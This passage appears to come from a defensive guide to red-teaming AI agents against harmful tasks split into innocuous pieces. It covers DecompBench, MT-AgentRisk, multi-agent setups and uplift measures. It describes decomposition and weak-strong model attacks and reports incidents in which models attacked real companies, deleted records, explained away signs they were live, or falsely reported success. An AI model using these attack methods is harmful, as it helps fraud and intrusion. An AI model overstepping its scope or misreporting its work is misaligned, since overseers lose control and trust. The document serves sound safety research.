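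OpenAI also disabled account bans for UK AISI. Towards the end of the work, universal jailbreaks against the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker with one account, but the misuse records include people who used free accounts or stolen credentials. Spreading the work across accounts may also spread the flags, so a test of split tasks should include some runs with bans switched on and a simulated attacker who has replacement accounts.

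The CAISI work shows why the time budget matters. The team first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

The subject of a test can matter as much as the hours spent on it. Xander Davies of UK AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A developer that tests only the best-defended subject will get a result that doesn't apply to other subjects, such as fraud.

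### Rules of engagement

Before testing starts, the team, the developer and any contractor should agree on rules of engagement, which are written limits on what the testers may attack, what they may do, and when they must stop.

The targets should be synthetic wherever possible. A Tarnwick test would use invented staff, a mailbox that cannot send messages outside the test, and a bank that exists only in the test software. Seah and colleagues chose synthetic tools, despite some loss of realism, because these could not cause unexpected harm outside the exercise. The loss matters less when testing whether the model agrees to help than when testing whether an attack would work.

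Anthropic now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing the boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, rather than as claims that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be misconfigured and the model can reach the internet after all.

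This advice complicates tests of claimed identity, because a prompt that lists approved targets also implies that somebody has approved the attack, which is the belief the tester wants to vary. The team can word the boundary neutrally and use the same wording in every version of the task, including the one with no claim. It should also enforce the boundary in the network, so that safety does not depend on the wording.

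A successful test can produce something dangerous, such as a convincing set of fraudulent documents or hazardous biological information. The team should decide beforehand how little output it needs to prove a failure, who may read that output, and when to delete it. Deng and colleagues note that long red-teaming sessions can cause testers distress and psychological harm, which is a reason to limit sessions and let testers decline a subject.

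Legal permission to attack a system has to come from its owner, so a developer testing its own product cannot authorise an agent to enter someone else's server. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime in many countries, under laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Outside researchers may also break a provider's terms of service by sending harmful requests, even if they intend to report what they find. A safe-harbour agreement, in which the provider promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules, reduces that risk but does not bind prosecutors or third parties. The agreement should name the accounts involved and cover both the contracting firm and its staff.

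The rules should also state what ends a run. A run should end at once if it makes contact with a real system, or if real personal data or a working password for an outside service appears. The team can also stop once the agent has done enough to prove the failure. A refusal should not end the run, because real attackers often try again. One named person should have the authority to halt the whole programme, and everyone involved should know how to reach them.

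### Verifying containment

In 2026 several companies learned that their models had reached real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

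Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left internet access open. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered protected systems at three companies in May. In one of those cases, the fictional target again had the same name as a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

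All three developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had checked the invented name but missed a little-known real domain. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that this was false.

In a test of claimed identity, the tester falsely tells the model that a target has agreed to an attack, to see whether the model will go ahead. If it does, and its tools can reach a real system, the test can result in a real break-in.

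A team cannot rely on the model to notice that its target is real and stop. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued in all four runs. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but continued in most of the reruns that Anthropic later made from points in the same record. Google said Gemini stopped itself in each case. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It withdrew that reading after further experiments, because Mythos 5 had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet.

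A small pilot would not have revealed the problem either. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of showing one. Reviewing records afterwards is also unreliable. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the fourth incident. A team therefore has to test the boundary directly.

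Anthropic's rules now require partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's own interface. Before the main runs, the partner should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The partner should also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved within the permitted scope, because agents that cannot reach their target often look for another route. During the runs, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end the exercise if the agent goes outside it.

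The monitor should check what the agent does as well as what it writes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, one that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

The team also needs to check names before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching domain since the test was built. Web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example" avoid this problem because internet standards reserve those endings, but a model may recognise them as artificial.

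Correct settings do not remove every risk. In OpenAI's case, which Reuters distinguishes from the others, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. In a UK AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, although eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm. Irregular argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it. That argument is stronger for measuring hacking ability than for testing whether a model notices a fraud split across tasks. A team can usually test the latter with a closed mailbox and saved web pages.

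The rules of engagement should also specify who reports an escape. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, but Google saw no need to announce the incidents publicly because it believed its safety checks had worked. Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them in September.

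## Testing whether an agent completes a harmful task given in pieces

Once a team has a contained environment, it can run the basic test of task splitting, which is to give an agent the same harmful task whole and in pieces and compare the results. The comparison is informative only if the agent would normally refuse the whole task and the pieces look harmless but still add up to it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes DecompBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed around these conditions, so its procedure is a useful model for other teams.

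### Building tasks that can be split

Each task in DecompBench must meet four criteria. The whole task must be harmful in itself. It must need several steps that depend on one another, so that no single action completes it. Each piece must look innocuous alone, but the pieces together must achieve the harmful goal. The whole task must also be too hard for a weak model that refuses nothing, because an attacker who could use such a model would have no reason to split the task.

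Tasks from older test sets often fit these criteria badly, because their designers did not expect anyone to split them. The Carnegie Mellon team therefore started from the structure of an attack and drew a dependency graph for each type. Each point in the graph is a step, and each arrow shows that one step needs the result of another. In a graph of the Tarnwick fraud, the letter and the invoice would both depend on finding out who supplies the company, and the message to the accounts office would depend on both documents.

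The researchers drew 101 of these graphs by hand. The graphs cover eight categories: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, harassment of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering, and attacks on software that other people will install. Software turned the abstract steps into concrete ones, using a catalogue of 335 actions available in the test environment, such as querying a database or posting a message. It matched the output of each step to the input of the next. One graph could produce several tasks. A language model rejected combinations that no real attacker would plausibly try. GPT-4o then wrote each request, which described the result the attacker wanted but not the steps.

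The final set contains 253 tasks, each of which the researchers checked by hand. Most require the agent to work across more than one service, and about one in nine also requires it to get information from a simulated colleague. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the set, so an overall score depends more on these two categories than on, say, harassment.

The graphs ensure that a task has several steps, but they don't supply innocuous pieces. Adding a record to a database is neutral until the task specifies a backdated record in an audit log. GPT-4o therefore wrote the pieces separately. It received only the harmful task and a description of the environment, roughly what an attacker would have, and produced three to nine pieces per task, with a mean of six.

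The three guard models that checked the pieces labelled 96.5 to 97.3 percent of them safe, on average, so each guard considered about 40 to 50 of the 1,522 pieces unsafe. If every flagged piece belonged to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks would contain one. A team that repeats the procedure should also report its results without the tasks with flagged pieces, to show how much they affect the refusal rate.

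### Running and scoring the two versions

The researchers tested seven models as agents, using the same software framework and each model's default safety settings. In the monolithic condition, an agent received the whole task in one prompt. In the decomposed condition, it received the pieces in order, and the software cleared the conversation history after each one. This imitates an attacker who opens a new account for every request.

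Files and database entries remained between pieces, so a later piece could use what an earlier one had produced. The software restored the environment for the next task only after the whole sequence was over. Tasks must run one at a time so that they don't interfere with each other, which makes the test slow. One model took about 15 hours to run through the undivided tasks and 36 hours for the split ones.

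Scoring depends on what changed in the environment. Each task has a list of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether a particular row is in the database or a particular file is on the server. Fixed rules decide about three quarters of them. GPT-4o decides the rest, which need judgement, such as whether a forged document is plausible. Its verdicts matched a human's on 91 percent of a sample of 150.

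An attack counts as a full success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any piece. If the agent neither refuses nor completes the task, the researchers record an execution failure.

In one run, the agent had to get information from three employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, so its later steps made none of the required changes. Like Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, it still reported success.

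### What the seven agents did

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent when given the same tasks in pieces. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent.

| Agent | Runs | Refused, whole | Refused, in pieces | Full success, whole | Full success, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
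| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3 | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small coding model that refused less than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole. Its success rate still doubled when the tasks came in pieces. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about a fifth when they were given whole and a third when they were split. Splitting therefore seems to make the work easier as well as hide its purpose, so a rise in attack success doesn't measure only the drop in refusals.

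Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude and GPT models, partly because they refused more. Of the 253 tasks, Opus 5 refused 37, completed 108, and failed 108 through errors, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. Those failures are not reliable protection, since a later version may not make the same errors.

Across all seven agents, execution errors accounted for 67.9 to 97.2 percent of the split tasks that did not fully succeed. Malformed commands were the most common cause for four of the agents. Other agents produced incorrect records or unconvincing forgeries. In 57 percent of GPT-5-mini's execution failures, the first error came in the last third of the sequence. DecompBench has no human operator. An operator who checked each result, as the GTG-1002 operators did, might have corrected many of these errors.

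The researchers ran the four larger models only once, to save money. When they repeated the test on the three smaller models, the rate of full success on split tasks had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are only 14 tasks apart, so a single run of each is poor evidence about which is safer. Refusals fell by at least 75 percentage points for all six agents that usually refused whole tasks, and variation of 2 to 4 points cannot explain a drop that large.

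In July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5 as cooperating with misuse less than any other model it had tested. On DecompBench, Opus 5 also refused more of the whole tasks than any other agent, which is consistent with that description. But a good score on visible misuse doesn't show that a model will also stop misuse that arrives in pieces.

To check the fourth criterion, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it passed only 5.9 percent of the checkpoints and fully completed no task. This confirms that the whole tasks are hard for a weak model, but the researchers did not test it on the pieces. If it could complete the pieces, the stronger agent might give an attacker little extra help.

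### Counting refused pieces and refused tasks

A refusal rate can refer to pieces or to whole sequences, and the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an agent refuses each of six pieces 2 percent of the time, and each refusal is independent of the others. The chance that at least one piece meets a refusal is:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114

The agent would therefore refuse at least one request in about 11 percent of tasks, although it refuses only 2 percent of all requests. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so readers need to know whether a published refusal rate counts tasks or requests.

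DecompBench reports refusals by task, with a range of 5.5 to 16.6 percent. With six pieces per task, and again assuming that refusals are independent, this corresponds to refusing about 1 to 3 percent of pieces. The guard models flagged about 3 percent of pieces, so the agents may have refused mainly the badly disguised ones, though the published figures don't show whether the refused pieces were the ones flagged.

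In practice, refusals within a task are probably not independent. The pieces share names and subject matter, so an agent that refuses one piece may also refuse the next. Refusals would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, and the share of tasks with at least one refusal would be below 11 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker gives up after a refusal. If he can reword each refused piece once, and the second attempt has the same independent 2 percent chance of refusal, only about 0.24 percent of tasks stay blocked. In DecompBench, no task reached full success if any piece was refused, but the attacker works from a fixed list. The same refusals would probably stop fewer attacks by the persistent attackers in the misuse records.

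### Keeping the pieces in one conversation

DecompBench's agents received each piece of a task in a separate conversation. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents on harmful tasks that a user spreads over several turns of one conversation, with the history kept. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 tasks, mostly harmful ones from existing test sets, which a model rewrote as sequences averaging about three turns. Splitting the tasks this way raised the share completed by an average of 16 percentage points across six models, ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals fell by 6.0 to 28.1 points.

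Only 30.4 percent of these sequences split the task into separate subtasks. In the others, the harmful instruction stays whole and the agent reaches it indirectly. The average therefore combines two kinds of attack, but Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 percent of the split tasks and 73.2 percent of the others, a difference within the margin of error.

The Carnegie Mellon team also ran three of its own agents on MT-AgentRisk. GPT-5-mini refused 46.0 percent of the whole tasks, about half its rate on DecompBench's whole tasks. It refused 24.4 percent of the multi-turn versions, about four times its rate on DecompBench's split tasks. The researchers conclude that MT-AgentRisk's whole tasks are less harmful and that its pieces may be less innocuous. Keeping the conversation history may also have helped the agent recognise the purpose. Whatever the reason, the falls in refusals on the two benchmarks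 aren't comparable.

The two benchmarks also differ on whether splitting a task into more pieces makes an attack more effective. DecompBench found no consistent trend, but its longer and shorter sequences come from different tasks. Li and colleagues made a better comparison by using the same 70 tasks at different lengths. Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 14.3 percent to 58.6 percent when they spread the tasks over ten turns. Lengthening the conversation without dividing the task further also raised the rate, though by less, so conversation length may explain part of the effect.

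Every piece in DecompBench came from one automated decomposer, and another might produce easier or harder ones. Li and colleagues tried two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, on 100 tasks. Both made every tested model less safe, and Claude's versions were slightly more effective. They then asked four red-team experts to split 25 tasks each by hand. Sonnet 4.5 completed 39 percent of those tasks when given them whole and 93 percent when given the experts' pieces. On a different sample of 100 tasks, automated splitting raised its completion rate from 44 to 88 percent. Automated splitting therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate what a skilled person could do, at least on this model. A team testing for a serious attacker should still have people write some of the pieces, especially if its decomposer is as old as GPT-4o.

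### When the system divides the work itself

In many products, a main agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents, so the system can divide a harmful request without any effort from the attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 13 arrangements of agents whole harmful requests for tasks involving a web browser, a desktop computer or programming.

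On the browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10 percent of the harmful requests when it worked alone and 38 percent when a planner divided the work between two specialists. When the agents communicated directly, without a coordinator, the rate was 7 percent, perhaps because each agent could see the full objective and refuse. Using a central coordinator was the riskiest way to connect the agents on the browser tasks but the safest on the programming tasks. A chain of agents was the riskiest setup for programming, at 42.5 percent. Hagag and colleagues say they can't yet explain these differences.

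Newer models mostly resisted. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the programming ones, whatever the arrangement. In DecompBench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly half of the split tasks. The results probably differ because at least one agent in the tests by Hagag and colleagues received the whole request and could refuse it before any work began, while no agent in DecompBench received the whole request.

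*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* reports a test of five models under 11 conditions. The test divided harmful queries among several files and, in some conditions, had sub-agents read them. The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.6-Plus was robust in every condition. DeepSeek V3.2 scored badly in one of the conditions with sub-agents. Gemma 4 31B was vulnerable when a single agent read the files, but almost never when sub-agents read them.

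Because the effects are so inconsistent, a team has to test the arrangement it plans to deploy. It also needs a single-agent baseline to tell whether delegation changed anything. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes one in which a single agent receives each hazardous task directly. Legitimate tasks of similar difficulty also help a team interpret a low completion rate. In the study by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-4o working alone completed only 4.5 percent of the harmful desktop tasks, but it also completed almost none of the legitimate ones, so the low figure may reflect a lack of skill.

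### Graphical interfaces

An agent may also refuse less often when it works through a graphical interface, even if its task is not split. Anthropic ran a small pilot for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its report on that model's capabilities and safety. An automated tester gave the model a desktop with ordinary office software. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, the model filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another, it worked on the accounts of a group that the scenario strongly implied was a violent gang. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results, and Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when models use graphical interfaces.

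NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying that the models sometimes supported such efforts "knowingly", in small ways, so a hidden purpose doesn't explain these cases. Anthropic reported no rate for the pilot and left it out of the main scores. The pilot is still a good reason to test an office agent that clicks through windows in that setting, with both whole and split tasks, because text-only tests may make it look safer than it is.

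### Is completing an innocuous piece a failure?

Suppose someone asks Tarnwick's agent, in a new conversation, to put a supplier's details into an invoice template, and the agent does so. The request is part of a fraud, but an honest clerk might have made the same request, so it isn't obvious that the agent did anything wrong.

The main objection to judging the models by DecompBench's results is that its third criterion is meant to select pieces that look innocuous alone. The more innocuous a piece looks, the weaker the case for blaming a model that completes it. On this view, the high success rates show a flaw in the surrounding system, where no component compared the pieces.

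Parts that are safe separately can also form an unsafe whole in other kinds of agent failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety is often "non-compositional" in this way, and discusses GTG-1002 as one of its cases. *Unsafe Only in Combination* applies the idea to an agent's tools. A private database and a tool that sends messages are each useful, but an agent with access to both can leak the data if it follows instructions in an untrusted message, a risk that testing each part alone would miss.

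*Hidden in Plain Sight* concludes that current safety mechanisms fail to reason reliably about intent that builds up across subtasks. This is fair to say of the whole system but harsh on the agents, because clearing the history removed most of the evidence of that intent. Earlier files and records were still in the environment, but the results don't show how often an agent could have worked out the plan from them.

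The results from Li and colleagues are harder to excuse, because their agents had the full conversation and still completed most of the harmful tasks. They also found that changing an agent's instructions could restore many of the refusals. Their defence, ToolShield, has the agent try harmful uses of each tool in a simulation before deployment and write short lessons, which become part of its instructions. With these lessons, Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 72 to 22 percent on the full benchmark, and from 93 to 18 percent on the experts' versions.

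The improvement apparently extended to true split tasks, which are a minority of MT-AgentRisk tasks. With the lessons in place, the six models refused about 45 percent of the split tasks on average, compared with 46 to 49 percent of the rest. Models that can recognise this many harmful sequences after reading a few pages of advice could have done better without it, so it is reasonable to call their weaker results without the advice a model failure.

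The defence did not make Sonnet 4.5 refuse any of 170 legitimate tasks, but these were general tasks. Only ten further tasks resembled the behaviour that the lessons warn against, which is too few to show that the model can tell an honest clerk from a criminal when both make the same request.

Whether the model is at fault therefore depends on what information it had. A red team can test this on its own system by running the same pieces in a single conversation and then in separate ones, alongside legitimate sequences that closely resemble them. If the agent refuses only in the single conversation, the model can detect the plan when it has the history, and the remedy is to give that history to some part of the system, such as a stateful monitor. If the agent completes the harmful sequence in both conditions, the developer also has to improve the model. If it refuses the legitimate sequences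 as well, it is reacting to the subject matter rather than to the plan.

The team should also test whether the model will split a harmful task itself, as Claude did for GTG-1002. DecompBench doesn't test this, because GPT-4o wrote the pieces for every agent. A model that refuses to split a harmful task has behaved well, but the attacker can have an older model split it and then bring the pieces back to the first model.

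## Measuring how much the pieces help an attacker

An attacker who uses an older model to split a task may be able to have it complete some of the pieces too. In the Tarnwick fraud, almost any open model can write a polite payment reminder, and a search engine will find free invoice templates. An agent that completes these pieces gives the criminal little that he couldn't get elsewhere.

This affects what the developer should fix. If a model refuses pieces that are easy to get elsewhere, honest users lose a useful service and the attacker is delayed by only a few minutes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes measuring harmful capability uplift, the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each promised to track some form of this uplift, but according to the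 paper their tasks, criteria and reporting differ so much that nobody can compare their results.

### The uplift formula

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, offer a cheaper measure that needs no human participants. They define misuse uplift, the gain over a weak model that refuses nothing, on a set of harmful tasks, T, as:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

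Here r_attack(T) is the share of tasks the attacker completes correctly by using the tested model in a particular way, such as by splitting each task. The second term, r_weak(T), is the share the weak model completes correctly when asked directly. The difference, Δ(T), is the uplift in percentage points.

Suppose fraud investigators judge 100 sets of forged documents made with the tested model's help and find 70 convincing. The uplift is 5 points if the weak model alone produces 65 convincing sets out of 100, but 60 points if it produces only 10, even though the tested model behaved the same way in both cases. Readers therefore can't interpret an uplift figure unless the report names the weak model.

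The formula also measures only whether the attacker succeeds, so it gives an uplift of zero for a model that lets him do in an hour what would otherwise take a month. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker can benefit from a provider's faster hardware or better tools even if he has a copy of the same model. A red team should record time and cost alongside the success rate, especially for campaigns like GTG-1002, where much of the benefit was speed.

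### Harmful information in permissible answers

Glukhov and colleagues measured uplift by how much an attacker learns. Their attacker was a small model facing a multiple-choice question. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer before it asked the larger model anything, p, and the probability after it had collected replies to its subquestions, p′. They defined the leakage of impermissible information as:

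IIL = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence grew, and multiplying by p′ reduces the score if the attacker still doubts the answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02, which makes sense because the second attacker still doesn't know the answer.

The measure doesn't require anyone to judge whether a single reply was harmful, so it works even when every reply is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues also counted how often a small model that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer. Splitting beat the jailbreak on this count too. It still worked against a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

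The paper also considers what would happen if a provider could limit the leakage from each reply to a small amount, ε. If an attacker asks k questions in separate conversations, the limit on the total leakage is kε when the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes, but it can be higher when they are not. To keep the total limit fixed while allowing more questions, the provider would have to make each reply less informative for honest users as well as attackers.

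The experiment is weaker evidence that attackers need to split their questions. Its questions came from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, answered more than 99.9 percent of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker with access to those models could have asked the questions directly.

### Combining a capable model with a weak one

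Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocuous parts with easy but harmful ones. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested an attacker who gives the difficult parts to a capable model with good refusal training and the harmful parts to a weak model that will do them.

The main experiment used 300 tasks in which the attacker wanted working software with a deliberate security flaw. A Claude 3 model received only the legitimate programming job, and a weak open model did the rest. For comparison, each model also attempted every task alone, first as a whole and then split into the two parts. Having one model do both parts shows whether any gain comes from combining two models or just from splitting the work.

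| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, both parts | Combined with Claude 3 Opus | Gain over whole task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 40.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero when it worked alone, mainly because it refused outright. In the combined attack, it added between 4 and 41 points, depending on the weak model it was paired with. Llama 2 13B seems to have been too weak to use the help, while Mixtral could already do much of the work itself. The uplift a red team measures therefore depends heavily on which weak model it picks, so it should test several, including the strongest one an attacker can freely obtain.

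Jones and colleagues found gains in three other areas: hacking scripts, explicit images, and messages meant to manipulate simulated social media users. Mixtral's success rate on the hacking scripts rose from 10.8 to 21.5 percent with help from Opus. Software split the tasks in this experiment, so the attacker didn't need to know how to divide them.

The exact rates deserve little weight today. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 graded the results without checks by security professionals. Brown and colleagues say that somewhat newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks in the paper. An attacker using those models would have no reason to split the tasks.

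### What happens to the claim that a model is safe

A developer can't show that its model gives attackers no help just by showing that each output is safe. In the software experiment, Opus wrote only ordinary code for the combined attack, yet its help raised the success rate of an attacker using Llama 2 70B from near zero to 43 percent. Glukhov and colleagues found the same problem with information.

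Opus's code contributed to harm, but that alone doesn't make Opus unsafe, because a programming textbook can contribute to harm too. Jones and colleagues accept that the benefits of a capability can outweigh its harms. Other researchers had already proposed judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, and Jones and colleagues warn that even a well-aligned model could add a lot. By this standard, safety is a matter of degree and can change without any change to the model. When someone releases a better open model, attackers may need the guarded one less, or they may be able to make better use of its answers.

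### Building questions that can show uplift

A test can't show uplift if the weak model already does well on it. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and most models scored over 80 percent after a simple jailbreak. So the team needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a guarded model refuses, and a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse.

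Their method for producing such questions is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. GPT-4.1 first rewrote WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful, which gave 4,800 candidates. The researchers kept the 4,042 whose answers three strong models agreed on, and then the 1,227 of those that a Claude Sonnet model refused. Finally, they kept only questions that weak models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology, plus 15 in computer security. The paper's appendix describes three rounds with a total of 7,500 candidates, not the 4,800 in the main text, but by either count, about 1 percent or less remained.

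The last filter removed more than nine in ten of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weak models had been guessing at random among four options, most of those questions would have survived, because a random guesser gets a question wrong on at least four of five tries about 63 percent of the time. The weak models evidently did much better than chance on most of what Claude refused, so counting Claude's refusals alone would have exaggerated how much it was withholding from attackers.

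### Attack results on seven models

The attacker in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that could query the tested model up to 12 times per question. Brown and colleagues compared two decomposition attacks, a standard one and their own improved version, with four jailbreaks. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly with each decomposition attack and with the best of the four jailbreaks for each model.

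| Tested model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Standard decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
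| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, where even the standard version did more than twice as well as any jailbreak. GPT-5 wasn't used to select the questions, so the filters didn't cause its low score when it was asked directly. It answered 48.3 percent of the subquestions but only about 1 percent of the original questions.

Both versions did worse than the best jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. These models answered most questions when asked directly, so an attacker had few refusals to avoid. But splitting doesn't always have an advantage on models that refuse often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly everything when asked directly, yet the best jailbreak did about as well on it as the improved decomposition. Splitting seems to have had an advantage on GPT-5 because that model also resisted the jailbreaks. If so, splitting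 will matter more as developers get better at stopping other attacks.

Splitting can also make answers worse. On a set of WMDP questions that GPT-4.1 was willing to answer directly, splitting lowered its accuracy. The gains on refused questions therefore come from getting an answer at all, not from better reasoning. On DecompBench, by contrast, splitting seemed to make long agent tasks easier. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), which studies ordinary tasks, reports that splitting can lower accuracy by up to 40 points, but that models from 2026 lose about 11 points less than their predecessors. If that also holds for harmful tasks, the loss of accuracy will deter attackers less than it used to.

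### How much of the gain was uplift

The uplift from GPT-5 is about 25 points. The formula subtracts the score of the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, from GPT-5's 50.6 percent, and Qwen performed close to random guessing, which gives 25 percent on questions with four options. Subtracting GPT-5's earlier score of 1.3 percent would give 49 points, but that score was low because the model refused. In a stricter comparison, Qwen split the questions and answered the pieces itself, scoring between 28 and 33 percent. Against that baseline, GPT-5 added about 17 to 23 points.

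Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with several stronger open models, using the standard decomposition. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 percent alone and 78 percent with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent both ways, so GPT-5 provided no uplift. An attacker using only Qwen3-235B would have done much better than one who combined GPT-5 with the small Qwen model.

Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, rising from 34 to 71 percent. But it refused some of the questions, which lowered its score when working alone. The formula requires a weak model that refuses nothing, so part of the gain comes from an unsuitable baseline. The researchers also spent less effort tuning the attack for these larger models and think it could do better. On Gemini 2.5, even Qwen3-235B gained 12 points, so a gain of zero for one pair of models doesn't rule out a gain for another.

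### From a correct answer to actual harm

The test has only 50 questions. Each is worth 2 points, so the improved attack's 5.3-point gain over the standard one on GPT-5 amounts to fewer than three questions. The paper gives an error of about 2 points for each score, which apparently reflects repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of 50 could change a score near 50 percent by more than that, since the standard error from sampling questions can be as high as √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. The 32-point gap between the improved attack and the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

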